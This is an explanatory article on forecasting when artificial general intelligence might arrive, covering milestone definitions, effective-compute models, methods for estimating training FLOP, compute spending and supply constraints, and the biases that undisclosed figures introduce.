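# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive from developers' data on compute and training

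## What is forecast, and the steps from data to a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate when it will arrive. Many current forecasts start from records of how much computation and data developers use to train their models, how quickly their methods improve, and how much better the models get as a result. Developers publish only some of these figures, so outsiders have to estimate the rest. Forecasters call the result a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. Giving only a single year leaves out most of that information.

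### How to read a timeline

A timeline can be summarized by three dates, its 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) gives several such summaries from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In one of them, Eli Lifland forecast when AI could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. He gave a 10% chance that this would happen by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

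That last tenth also includes the possibility that it never happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AGI sooner than most forecasters do, still gave about a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. Neither of them distinguished "very late" from "never" in these figures. If there is any chance of "never", the average arrival date is infinite, which is a good reason to quote medians.

Forecasters often plot the full distribution as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. The curve never falls, and it crosses 50% at the median. Its rise between two years is the probability of arrival between them. If it levels off at 90%, the remaining 10% is the probability that the milestone never arrives.

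*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) uses as an example Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The cumulative probability is therefore 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. The most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The mode comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

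People easily confuse these statistics. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere that compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with a median-based date from a newer model, which made the revision look bigger than it was. A forecast also needs its date of issue, because forecasters revise their estimates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April 2026 Lifland had moved his median for automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo had moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028.

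### The milestones

"AGI" is loosely defined. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see from the valley but have trouble placing once the mist thickens around them. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier systems already qualify. Ord would set a higher standard but grants that the matter is debatable. Forecasters who want something easier to check pick narrower milestones.

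The AI Futures Project uses a sequence of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The two differ mostly in "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A later milestone is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top experts at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues' test for TED-AI is whether it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

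Surveys of AI researchers use other terms. High-level machine intelligence means machines that outperform people at every task, while full automation of labour also requires the economy to put such machines to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median forecasts in a large 2023 survey were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labour. The framing of the questions can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

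Other groups include cost in their definitions of AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade the forecast "AGI 2027", describes the definition used by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and practised forecasters. Under this definition, AGI must beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast was 2050. The "AGI 2027" forecast comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which attaches no definition to it.

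Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, splits the term in two. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers everything human minds can do, including new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects the full version three to six years after the minimal one. And METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a milestone just short of complete, because in that model AI approaches full automation of AI research and development but never gets there. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

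These dates are for different events, so the gaps between them don't necessarily show disagreement. LEAP's 2050 is about nearly all non-physical work at a set price, while METR's 2032 is about a single industry's research. One person's dates also differ by event. In January 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI.

Forecasts for two milestones can be compared in one case, when the later milestone includes everything the earlier one requires. The later milestone's probability by any given date then cannot be higher. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can presumably also write the code, so a forecaster who gives TED-AI a higher probability of arriving by 2030 than the Automated Coder has made an error.

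Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord notes that their medians were very different, even though their distributions overlapped a lot. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about people who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

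### The basic vocabulary

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, and the training procedure adjusts it after each batch to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the procedure adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

Training compute is the total number of operations in all of these stages. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for values with a fractional part.

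Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is convenient for researchers because it falls smoothly as training grows, but it doesn't directly measure how useful a model is for work. Two other measures are closer to what a forecaster cares about. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes a capabilities index that combines scores from many tests into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on it. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update put the current level at 161 and the pace at 15 points a year. The other measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

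### From compute to a date

The inference from compute records to an AGI date has four premises:

1. The training compute of the largest models grows at a known rate.
2. Better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute, at a rate that researchers can estimate.
3. The product of the two, called effective compute, predicts how capable a model will be.
4. Some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, under whichever definition the forecaster has chosen.

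If all four hold, AGI becomes possible when effective compute passes the required amount. Call the requirement R and the effective compute available at date t E(t). Then

**P(AGI by t) = P(R ≤ E(t))**

with E(t) equal to training compute times the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. Both sides of the inequality are uncertain, so each needs a distribution of its own.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies spending on training by the computation a dollar buys to estimate physical FLOP for each year. It then adjusts for improvements in algorithms to get effective FLOP. The model compares this figure with a probability distribution over the effective FLOP needed to train a transformative AI, and calculates a probability for each year that someone trains one. Transformative AI is usually defined as AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

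*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, calculates the growth rate by multiplying three yearly factors. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware rises to 2.5 times its previous level, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10.

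To illustrate the formula, suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and that a forecaster gives a 10% chance that no amount of it is enough for AGI. The forecaster spreads the other 90% evenly over the five powers of ten between ten times and a million times today's level. After three years, effective compute has grown a thousandfold and covered two of those five powers of ten, so the probability that AGI has arrived is 0.9 × 2/5, or 36%. The median arrival date is a little under four years away, and the probability levels off at 90% after six years.

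If the same forecaster raises the top of the range for the requirement from a million to a trillion, the median moves to about seven years away, even though no measured number has changed. Keeping the original range but cutting growth to a factor of about three a year would have a similar effect, with a median of about seven and a half years. Greater uncertainty about the requirement can therefore delay the forecast date as much as a serious slowdown in the industry.

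Of the terms in the forecast, past training compute is the closest to data, though outsiders have to estimate much of it. Genewein and colleagues call compute growth the more tractable part, because it has been fairly steady for a decade or longer, and they call translating compute into capability the hard part. Past algorithmic progress is inferred from how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance, and Genewein and colleagues cite estimates from 3-fold to 6-fold a year. Every future value is an extrapolation, which depends on a judgement that the trend will continue, even when the trend so far is solid.

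The requirement, R, is the term with the weakest evidence. No training run has yet produced an AGI, at least under the stricter definitions, so forecasters have to estimate R from an analogy or by extending a trend in test scores. Lifland and colleagues say that only some of their model's parameters rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Forecasters may also use judgement to adjust a model's output. In August 2026 their colleague Brendan Halstead got a 70% probability of the Automated Coder by January 2030 from a model, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

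The third premise is partly circular. To say that a new algorithm is equivalent to three times the compute, one must define equal performance, which requires a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project points out that effective compute can't be defined without such a measure. A different measure could give a different rate of algorithmic progress. The group also describes treating training compute as a single number that determines capability as "increasingly fraught".

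The formula also leaves out anything that might stop developers from using the compute they could have. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have explicitly assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it. Estimating the probability of AGI in the actual world requires a separate adjustment for such obstacles.

### The first forecasts of this kind

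The method began with comparisons between computers and the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, and matching a brain 100,000 times as large takes 100 trillion. He had earlier estimated one trillion in the 1970s and 10 trillion in the mid-1980s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to have enough power by about 2020 or 2030, and that he later expected the same of a $1,000 machine by about 2030. Lifland and colleagues credit him with an AGI date of 2010, given in 1988, and 2040, given in 1999. These accounts probably differ partly because they assume different machines and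 partly because some dates are for the hardware and others for the intelligence. Lifland and colleagues also report that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Legg each settled on the late 2020s in about 2000. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy thought all along that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. By 2004 a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, which cost about six million dollars, had passed Moravec's 1980s figure for the whole brain, but no human-level AI followed. Brain-speed hardware was evidently not sufficient by itself, and Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 turned to the compute needed to train human-level AI.

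## Training compute: how it is counted, estimated and projected

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, outsiders estimate it either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used to train it.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass through the model takes two operations per parameter. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

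**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

If the developer trains a model on the same text several times, each pass counts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

This shortcut can be quite inaccurate for small models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of models, counts the operations layer by layer for the 2017 Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The full count comes to 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, while the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. The difference is mostly because 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables, which the computer reads without multiplying anything. These tables hold a tiny share of the parameters in the largest current models, so the error nearly disappears.

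### Estimating from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model itself:

**Training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%. Peak speed depends on the number format, because chips work faster when they store each number less precisely.

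Developers often leave out one of these details. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days, but did not give the number format. Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming a 16-bit format and 30% utilisation. For the medical model MedBERT, the estimate could change by a factor of four depending on the format.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model from July 2024 with downloadable weights, to try both methods. Meta's technical paper gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

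6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ **3.8 × 10^25 FLOP**

For the hardware method, the documentation released with the model gives 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. The paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%:

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ **4.4 × 10^25 FLOP**

The second answer is about 16% higher. The chip hours may include restarts after failures and some later training, neither of which is in the first calculation. If the utilisation were unknown, guesses from 30% to 50% would give estimates between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25. That is a small error for forecasting, since the compute used in the largest runs grows by more than that in a few months. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

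### Epoch AI's database

Most work on compute trends relies on Epoch AI's database, which has over 3,700 models. Epoch AI finds them through literature reviews, conference proceedings, historical accounts and readers' suggestions. It calls a model notable if, for example, it was the best of its kind when released, has over 1,000 citations or has a million monthly users. In December 2026, Our World in Data, a publisher of charts and research on global trends, counted 1,102 notable models dating back to 1950.

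Where a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure. Otherwise it estimates the figure and labels how uncertain the estimate is. A "Confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. Epoch AI treats these ranges as 90% intervals, so the true figure should fall outside the range for about one record in ten. GPT-4 is Speculative because its estimate rests on second-hand reports of the training run's length and hardware. At the growth rates below, a factor of 30 equals more than two years of growth in training compute.

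When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, outsiders usually estimate it from chips, spending or test scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* gives the type as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. Each of these can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them do 10^20 a second, or 8.6 × 10^24 a day. They would take about 109 days to reach Epoch AI's estimate for Astra of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a plausible length for a run, but so are 60 and 200 days, so the chip count alone can't settle the total. If OpenAI used an 8-bit format for most of the work, the same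 chips could have done up to twice as much per day.

The same formula can be used with spending, once the dollars are converted into chip hours. At $2 per H100 hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip hours, which at 30% utilisation gives 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rental price is a further source of error, because developers don't all pay the same rate.

As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach the scores in question. To check the method, it holds back some of the scores and sees whether the estimates stay reasonable. It may also restrict the comparison to models trained with similarly efficient methods, since otherwise a developer with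 better algorithms would appear to have used more compute than it did. These estimates can't serve as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are derived from measures of capability, and Epoch AI says to exclude them from any such analysis.

### The trend so far

According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. Over sixteen years, that is a more than ten-billion-fold increase. Astra has the highest estimate in the database, at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. If the record kept growing 4.3-fold a year from there, the largest training run in September 2029 would use about 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

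That projection extrapolates a trend whose most recent data are weak. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Individual models also depart from the average trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times as large as the one before. If GPT-5 had kept to that pattern when it came out in the summer of 2025, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Astra came out a year later and still falls slightly short of that.

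Projections of the number of large models are even less certain than projections of the size of the largest one. Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in a conservative scenario, and about 80 in an aggressive one.

### Final runs and research compute

These figures are all for final runs, which produce the named models. Before starting one, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Research compute includes all of this work as well as the final runs. Better algorithms come from the experiments, so a forecaster who counts only final runs misses much of what drives progress.

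Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research budget went to final runs at three companies:

| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

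The OpenAI figure came from earlier work by Epoch AI. The other two became possible in January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange and disclosed in their listing documents what they had spent on compute for research and development. Both companies had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs separately. They matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later, reasoning that a company pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars, assuming chip prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to see how much the result could vary.

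The low and high ends of the price range differ by a factor of 2 and those of the utilisation range by 2.3, so together they can change a model's estimated cost by nearly a factor of five. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but couldn't remove the research behind them. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives utilisation of 5% to 20% and the appendix gives 1% to 10%, and it's unclear which range produced the results.

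These shares are of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, with more failed jobs and idle time, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. But Z.ai's documents don't separately report spending on its own research hardware, so its true research budget was larger than $216 million and the share spent on final runs was smaller than 12.3%.

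Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip some of the experiments. A follower can learn from rivals' publications or train on text that their models produce, so it should be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. With three companies and such wide margins, the only safe conclusion is that most of the money goes to something other than final runs.

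Companies may release more data. Denain and Wu hoped for further disclosures when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares, and Anthropic's filing has since given quarterly compute costs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation.

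### What the companies spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3-fold a year. OpenAI started from a higher base and has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

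Higher prices account for some of this growth. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent in the quarter went on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under long contracts, according to the company's filing. GPU hours also became about 30% more expensive between the start of 2026 and May, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). A forecaster who converted Anthropic's spending into FLOP at last year's prices would overestimate its compute.

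Electrical power gives a more direct view of capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into computing power, measured in the number of H100 chips that would provide it. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power supply, about 17-fold over the two years. For other developers the group relies more on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. Its estimates for December 2025 were:

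| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips, and outsiders don't know how many the AI labs use and how many serve cloud customers or rank posts in social media feeds.

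Developers don't have to put any of this spending into a bigger model. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 ran its products for users, and most of the other half probably went to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier the same year, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Customers had found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI was getting more from the later stages of training, but it hadn't yet worked out how to use far more compute there and had little time to try because of competition.

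Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that "GPT-6" would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction was right, since OpenAI described Astra as its largest run ever. Even so, the dip shows that one or two releases are not enough to establish a slowdown or a speed-up.

### What could slow the growth

Longer training runs have been one source of growth in training compute. Training time for the largest language models has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. This can't go on indefinitely, because a developer that wants the best possible model by a given date has to begin with older chips and methods if it starts earlier.

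The best length for a training run depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, waiting a year to start makes each month of training 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive. A run of T years that must end on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T, which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's 90% interval for this limit is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Faster progress shortens the best run, to less than six months if algorithms improve 6-fold a year.

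On past trends, training runs would reach the limit on their length in May 2027 (median estimate, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Without the 1.4-fold yearly increase from longer runs, growth in compute would slow from 4.3-fold to about 3.1-fold a year, and after three years the largest run would be about 29 times its present size instead of 80. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. OpenAI seems to be doing this, as PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for whatever comes next. The limit may also be further away than the median suggests. If the rough calculation for Astra is right, its run lasted under four months, and a run of the same kind could more than double in length before reaching the limit.

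The supply of chips is probably the harder constraint. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Factories can't easily speed this up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. OpenAI could quadruple its computing power each year because it was taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, so they can keep increasing their share for a while. If their combined share is 20%, and they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and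 over 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total.

Growth in training compute also depends on financing. Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the available chips, keeping up 4-fold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Only an economy that AI was already speeding up dramatically could pay for that. In the near term, however, money seems to be available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth. Anthropic's deal of October 2026 supports this view. Dina reports that three banks and the investment firm Blackstone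 will fund a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, and that Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. The arrangement gets around the limits of Anthropic's own income, but it also shows that lenders wanted somebody else to carry part of the risk.

Power supply has kept pace so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its power supply will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from 3-fold in the past. With better chips, its computing power would still grow faster than its power supply.

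Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop if these limits take effect. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year still adds to its stock for as long as the old ones work, and each year's purchase is more powerful than the last. But Epoch AI thinks growth can't continue at the present rate beyond the next few years unless the economy changes fundamentally. A forecaster who extends the 4.3-fold trend through the 2030s therefore makes a strong assumption about the economy as well as about computing.

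## Missing figures and selective disclosure

Half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) presents a timeline of leading models in which none of the figures come from developers. Almost no model from the past year has even a crude outside estimate. According to Our World in Data, the seven highest figures in the database all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None belongs to an Anthropic model, although Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had more computing power in use at the end of 2025 than Meta's AI lab or xAI's successor. The database alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's training runs were smaller or just harder to estimate.

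*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) explains that outsiders can't tell how much of past progress came from more compute and how much from better methods unless they know how much compute went in. The split matters for forecasts because new chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, which could slow progress if it has recently come mostly from more compute. Better methods don't face the same limits.

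### When developers stopped publishing

In 2020 OpenAI published everything an outsider needed to check GPT-3's training compute: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Google did much the same in 2022 for PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. Two months later Google withheld the size of PaLM 2.

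Developers that let people download their models kept publishing training figures for longer. Meta published them for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the parameters, tokens and chip hours for its V3 model that December. These companies had less to hide, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. But training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Complete figures therefore do not show that a model was among those trained with the most compute at the time.

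Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the 2025 edition the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, so part of the drop may come from these changes. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions. But IBM isn't competing to train the largest models, so it probably gives away less by answering.

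### Random and non-random gaps

How much harm a missing figure does depends on why it is missing. Let C be a model's training compute, let X be the facts that outsiders know about every model, such as its developer and release date, and let R equal 1 if the compute figure is available. The data are missing at random if

**P(R = 1 | C, X) = P(R = 1 | X)**

If, among models with similar public characteristics, the chance that a compute figure is known doesn't depend on how much compute the model used, a forecaster can estimate the missing figures from the known ones for such models. For example, if Google published compute figures for every second model regardless of size, those figures would be a fair guide to the compute used for its other models.

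The equation fails if the chance of publication depends on the compute itself, even after allowing for X. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Suppose ten otherwise similar models come out in one year, five trained with 10^25 FLOP and five with 10^26. Developers publish four of the small totals and one of the large ones. The typical published figure (the geometric mean) is then 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.2 × 10^25 for all ten models. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help, because the error comes from which totals developers publish.

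The known figures can't show which situation holds, since the evidence would be in the values that nobody has. A forecaster needs information from elsewhere, such as chip counts, leaks or a late disclosure. Without it, if exactly half of the figures are missing, the median of the full set could be anywhere from the smallest known figure to the largest. Missing figures affect the record for the largest run less, because a missing model can raise it but never lower it. However, the highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be an overestimate, and a "Speculative" estimate can be about 30 times too high.

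### Four selection effects

Models first drop out at Epoch AI's test of notability. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists performance, citations, users, historical significance and a training cost of over a million dollars as ways to qualify. The cost criterion selects directly for compute, so the typical notable model used more compute than the typical model. The largest run is unaffected, since any model that expensive qualifies. The test may also distort growth, because citations take years to accumulate. A cheap academic model from 2026 may not qualify yet, while an expensive one qualifies at once. That would make recent models look larger on average than they are and exaggerate growth in the average by an unknown amount.

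Which developers publish has a larger effect on forecasts. Suppose that the largest runs really grow fourfold a year for four years, so that they end up 256 times as large as they began. Every developer publishes at the start, but by the end only those whose runs are five times smaller than the largest still do. The published record then rises 256 ÷ 5 = 51.2-fold over four years:

51.2^(1/4) ≈ **2.7-fold a year**

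A forecaster who extends this trend for three more years starts from a figure that is five times too low and then assumes growth that is too slow. The final estimate is about 17 times too low, which is equivalent to a two-year delay at the true growth rate.

The error in the growth rate comes from the change in who publishes. If the published runs had been five times smaller all along, the forecaster would have underestimated the level of compute but measured its growth correctly. A gap that opens up to a factor of k over T years divides the measured yearly growth by k^(1/T). A fivefold gap therefore divides it by 2.2 if the gap opens over two years, but only by 1.1 over sixteen. Epoch AI's 4.3-fold yearly trend since 2010 could still be fairly accurate despite a gap of this size (the true figure would be about 4.8), but a claim that growth has slowed in the past two years could be entirely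 wrong.

Epoch AI fills some of the gaps with its own estimates. This changes which developers the data covers, but the sample is still selective because compute is easier to estimate for developers that advertise their data centres. If those developers also have unusually large training runs, the available figures will overstate how much compute the others use. The direction of this bias can't be known in advance.

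Failed and unreleased models never appear in the data. Their absence makes developers' total computation look smaller than it is, and it can make the largest run look smaller, but never larger. It also makes compute look more productive. Suppose that runs of a certain size are equally likely to produce models that score 140, 150 and 160 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that the developer scraps every model that scores 140. The released models average 155, five points above the true average. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, five points is equal to four months of progress. The real distortion may be smaller, because developers release some disappointing models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

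Finally, developers use models internally before they release them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a chart that Anthropic published in early December. The chart included internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. An outsider who dates progress by releases is therefore at least three months behind on the August model, and a trend that grows 4.3-fold a year grows 1.4-fold in three months.

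A constant delay shifts the whole curve later without changing its slope. A lengthening delay also flattens it. If the delay rose from one month to seven over two years, outsiders would see only 18 months of progress in 24 months, and 4.3-fold annual growth would look like 3.0-fold. The delay matters particularly for milestones such as the Automated Coder, which a company would reach with its internal models, possibly before the public had seen them.

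### Anthropic's statement about 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. His post gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates.

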